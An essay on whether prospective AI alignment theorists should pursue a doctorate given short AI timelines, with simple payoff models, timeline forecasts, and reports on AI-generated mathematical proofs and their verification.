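It is hard to tell whether a short programme has worked as a substitute for a doctorate. A fellow who leaves after ten weeks with a new definition of agency may have discovered something or reinvented an idea that a logician would recognise at once, and no examiner will tell the fellow which. Mathematical depth still matters in this field. The proofs behind logical induction are long and technical, and Soares and Taylor wrote the paper on it with two people who had doctorates in mathematics. Someone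 who skips the doctorate would benefit from working with such colleagues for a few years after the fellowship.

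## The length of a doctorate and the pace of AI

A student who starts a five-year doctorate in the autumn of 2027 will finish in 2032. If AI systems take over most research before then, or somebody builds a dangerous system in 2030 that better theory might have made safe, the student will have spent the last useful years in training. When it added three Fellowship cohorts in August, Iliad (2026) wrote that "timelines are short" and that people should therefore enter the field as soon as possible. Iliad also cited the number and quality of its applicants, so it might have expanded even if it had expected longer timelines.

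This argument clearly works if human research stops mattering in three years and clearly fails if that takes 50. A rough model with illustrative numbers helps to find the point where it stops working.

### How long a doctorate takes to pay off

Suppose someone without a doctorate produces one unit of useful research a year. With a doctorate lasting *d* years, the same person produces nothing until graduation and *q* units a year afterwards. If human research stays useful for *T* more years, the total is *T* without the doctorate and *q*(*T* − *d*) with it, so the doctorate leads to more research when *T* is greater than *qd*/(*q* − 1). For a five-year doctorate, *T* must be greater than 7.5 years if the training triples output and 15 years if it raises output by half.

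Nobody knows *T*, so suppose that each year has the same chance of being the last useful one, and that the average horizon is *m* years. The student graduates in time with probability e^(−*d*/*m*) and, because the yearly chance never changes, can then still expect *m* more years. A student who does the doctorate therefore produces *qm*e^(−*d*/*m*) units on average, compared with *m* for one who starts work now, so the doctorate leads to more output when *m* is greater than *d*/ln *q*. The average horizon now only has to exceed 4.6 years if training triples output, or 12.3 years if it raises output by half.

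Uncertainty about how long useful research will last reduces the gain in output needed to justify a doctorate, because the student can lose at most five years of output but can gain far more if the horizon turns out to be long. If the horizon averages five years and a doctorate triples output, the doctorate produces 5.5 units on average and starting work now produces 5. Even so, the student will probably regret choosing the doctorate, because there is a 63 per cent chance that useful research ends before graduation and only a 22 per cent chance that it lasts the 7.5 years the doctorate needs to come out ahead.

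The model may give those long horizons too much weight. If powerful AI takes 30 years to arrive, many other people will have time to work on alignment, and one more theorist will matter less. If the value of a year's research falls by 10 per cent every year, an average horizon of ten years is equivalent to one of about five years without that decline. That is long enough to justify a doctorate that triples output, but far too short to justify one that raises it by half. The model's constant yearly chance of AI taking over research also favours the doctorate. Someone who is nearly sure that this will happen in 2031 or 2032 should use the thresholds for a known horizon.

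However, few students produce nothing for five years. The table gives the shortest horizon, in years, at which a doctorate is worthwhile under different assumptions. "Half output" means the student does half as much useful research during the degree as they would have without it.

| Doctorate | Known horizon, output triples | Known horizon, output rises by half | Average horizon, output triples | Average horizon, output rises by half |
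|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years, no output | 7.5 | 15 | 4.6 | 12.3 |
| Five years, half output | 6.25 | 10 | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| Three and a half years, no output | 5.25 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 8.6 |

A short British doctorate helps about as much as doing useful work during a longer one, if the student already knows enough mathematics to start research immediately. A student who would do as much useful research in the doctorate as outside it loses nothing by enrolling. This is realistic for someone writing a thesis on debate, but much less so for someone spending two years on courses and examinations.

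Students can also leave. Suppose the horizon is equally likely to be 4 or 20 years, a researcher produces one unit of work a year, and a doctorate raises that by half. Starting work now produces 12 units on average, and a five-year doctorate produces 11.25. But if it becomes clear after two years that the horizon is short, a student who then leaves still gets two years of work, which raises the doctorate's average to 12.25. In this example, the option to leave makes the doctorate the better choice, but only if the student recognises the short horizon in time and is willing to give up an unfinished degree.

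A three-month fellowship delays a researcher's later work much less than a doctorate does. If it raises later output by only a tenth, the extra output makes up for those three months within three years. The argument from time therefore favours short programmes over doctorates, but only for people who already know enough mathematics to benefit from a short programme.

No study has measured *q*. It could be very large in the most mathematical work, because someone who can't prove the theorem gains little from starting early. But with a known horizon, even a doctorate that made a student a thousand times more productive would be worthwhile only if the horizon were longer than the degree.

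### What forecasters expect

Forecasts disagree so much that they support either decision. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, forecasts some of the fastest progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. A five-year doctorate would span 13 to 15 doublings. If the trend lasted that long, systems that could do one-hour tasks when the student enrolled would do tasks of more than 10,000 hours by graduation, longer than the 8,000 or so hours the student would have worked on the whole degree. But trends fitted to a few years of data often don't last five more, and the measure relies on tasks that are easier to mark than a new theory of agency.

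The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) is among the slower forecasts. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2100 and, if so, put it at 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, put it at 2047. Because the model assumes a constant yearly chance, the median horizon is 0.69 times the average. For a student starting in 2027, a median of 2050 is 23 years away, so the average horizon is about 33 years, which is long enough for every doctorate in the table.

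That date is probably too late for this purpose. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could overtake theorists long before it overtakes lawyers and nursing managers. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Resolution is planning for superintelligence within the next few years, and describes two to three years as a short timeline. If the average horizon is three years, a five-year doctorate with no output along the way would have to multiply later output by more than five to be worthwhile. On this view, starting a doctorate makes sense only if the thesis itself will be useful. Someone whose median date for superintelligence is 2035 has an average horizon of about 11.5 years. Enrolling then makes sense if they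 expect the training to double their output, but not if they expect it to add only a quarter.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

AI may also change *q* while the student is still enrolled. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model, which Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes as preprints on 372 problems. A doctoral student can easily spend a year on one result, whereas the average result in this set used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

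International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the published results cover about 9 per cent of them. The model may have solved more, since OpenAI released only the results it considered significant.

Checking has gone slowly. By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day, because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two used, and revised 14 more. It is unclear who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers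 on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors that may be serious. So the release almost certainly contains much correct new mathematics, but nobody can yet say exactly which parts are correct.

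Mathematicians have found it even harder to understand the proofs. One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. It has a Lean certificate, but the day after the release Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs. Aaronson is a complexity theorist at UT Austin, where he has started a course on alignment theory. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, and told him that the manuscript read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague would have thrown out one of the papers if he had received it as a journal editor.

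Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have unpacked an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the full hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and two Lean organisations have confirmed it, according to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*.

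### If machines do the proving

The simplest conclusion is that technical skill is losing its value. A student who spends five years learning to prove theorems in complexity theory may graduate to find that a model can prove them in an afternoon. Complexity theorists have particular reason to worry, because on 26 October OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. UK AISI's plan to turn gaps in debate into well-defined problems for specialists would work just as well, and perhaps sooner, if models solved those problems instead.

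Someone else can also solve a thesis problem before the student finishes. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first. He feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas. That would hurt students in small fields most, since they depend on a few experts elsewhere to tell them what is worth trying.

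Supervisors are also losing some of their best training problems. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), recorded at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Ravi Vakil of Stanford described a type he considers excellent, in which the student has to prove that a known theorem also holds in a slightly different setting, where the supervisor already knows it must. This requires the student to understand the original proof thoroughly. Vakil said that models can now solve such problems and should be allowed to, and that supervisors are looking for replacements.

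Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers argued that the exercise still had a purpose, because adapting the proof teaches the student why it works even if a model can already give the answer. He compared giving homework to an AI with using a forklift to lift weights at the gym. This is a good reason to do the exercise in the first year of a doctorate. But a student also needs publications, and a journal has little reason to publish an adaptation that anyone can get from a model.

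If a five-year doctorate produced no output along the way and raised later output by only a fifth, a researcher would need a known horizon of 30 years, or an uncertain one averaging 27, to make up for the lost time. Few people who worry about AI expect to have that long.

### Stating the right theorem

However, checking a proof by computer doesn't establish whether the theorem matters. Suppose a model proves that every training method satisfying five conditions produces an honest AI system, and Lean accepts the proof. If two of the conditions contradict each other, the theorem is true but applies to no method. A good mathematician would ask for an example of a method that meets the conditions. An alignment theorist would also ask whether "honest" in the theorem means telling the truth or only saying what a human judge believes.

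Even matching a formal proof to a written one can be difficult. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who reads the paper to learn why the result is true could therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

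There is a dispute about the theorem itself in OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem of proving that the theory exists. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, but they said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

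Peter Woit of Columbia objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved something weaker than the prize problem requires. The official problem statement excludes existence proofs that rely on compactness alone. Such a proof takes a sequence of approximations and shows that some of them must approach a limit, without establishing what the limit is like. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on, every second term approaches 0 and the others approach 1, so knowing that some limit exists isn't enough to identify it. Woit's tone is very hostile to OpenAI, but his objection is precise. If he is right, the Lean code could be flawless and the prize problem still unsolved.

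Alignment theory has many more problems whose precise statement is still unsettled than number theory, where people have agreed for over a century on what the Riemann hypothesis claims. The proof assistant Lean would probably have rejected the flawed first proof of the prover–estimator debate theorem, but it could not have supplied the new definition of stability needed to fix the proof.

Spotting wrong proofs may become more valuable for a while, because models are producing proofs much faster than anyone can formalise them. It will become less valuable again if models learn to write the Lean code for everything they prove. The ability to state the right theorem seems safer, but perhaps not for long. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions its model answered, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI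 didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this.

Suppose that a well-trained theorist can direct many models and select their useful theorems, and so produces ten times as much as an untrained person with the same models. A five-year doctorate would then lead to more total output than starting work untrained if the horizon were known to be at least 5.6 years, or were uncertain with an average of at least 2.2 years. Progress in AI could make training in judgement much more valuable than before, even as it makes training in routine proofs nearly worthless.

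### Learning judgement without the drudgery

It may be hard to develop this judgement without doing some of the proofs. Kontorovich pointed out that Gauss might never have noticed how the frequency of primes relates to the logarithm if he hadn't made long tables by hand. Kontorovich would still accept that trade-off to have the technology. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. He compared his own work to telling a story, with proofs as part of its grammar. Vakil said that his graduate students are already brilliant when they arrive, and that he teaches them this storytelling.

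All three are established professors who want doctoral programmes to survive, and they spoke ten weeks before OpenAI's release. But other mathematicians have said much the same since. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as what is true. She called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, also quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim. He said an AI proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his research, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it.

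AI could also shorten the training. Kontorovich said that a student who doesn't understand a word no longer has to wait days for the professor's office hours. If good use of AI cut a five-year doctorate to three, a doctorate that triples output would need a known horizon of only 4.5 years. But he also described test scores splitting between students who use AI to understand the material and students who use it to do their homework. The second group would take just as long to become theorists, or never become theorists.

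A doctorate for an alignment theorist should therefore probably change more in content than in length. The student still needs to prove hard results unaided in the first year or two, and after that should spend more time on definitions, counterexamples and the gap between a formal statement and a real system. Some departments have begun to adapt their admissions. Vakil's department, for example, now interviews applicants to see what they understand, because written work is becoming poor evidence of it.

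### Resolution's case for automation

Resolution wants to have models do much of the theoretical work. Its founders argue that coding agents have been good enough since late 2025 to run experiments automatically, and that models have more recently begun to do serious mathematical research. They cite a model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Kontorovich, people used ideas from that disproof to settle another problem within about a week.

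The founders think theory makes automation safer because it provides a second way to reject bad ideas. Suppose models propose 1,000 ideas, of which ten are sound, and an experiment catches 90 per cent of the unsound ones without rejecting any sound ones. That leaves 99 unsound ideas among the ten sound ones. An equally good theoretical check that makes different mistakes would cut the 99 to about ten, leaving about 20 ideas for researchers to examine by hand. If it made the same mistakes as the experiment, it would remove none of the 99.

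Resolution isn't confident that this will work in time, even if the models are trying to help. Models make mistakes, and the hardest to catch are those that depend on research taste, which the best people still have more of than models do. Resolution hopes to collect experts, let them direct a lot of automated work, and record their decisions so that models can learn from them.

This plan needs people with the judgement that takes longest to train. Resolution's founding announcement said it didn't plan to develop researchers who still need substantial mentorship. The founders worried that this might reduce opportunities for those researchers, which they would regret because they expect new ideas to become more valuable if automation succeeds. If the transition takes ten years instead of three, Resolution will need theorists who are now undergraduates, and somebody else will have to train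 them.
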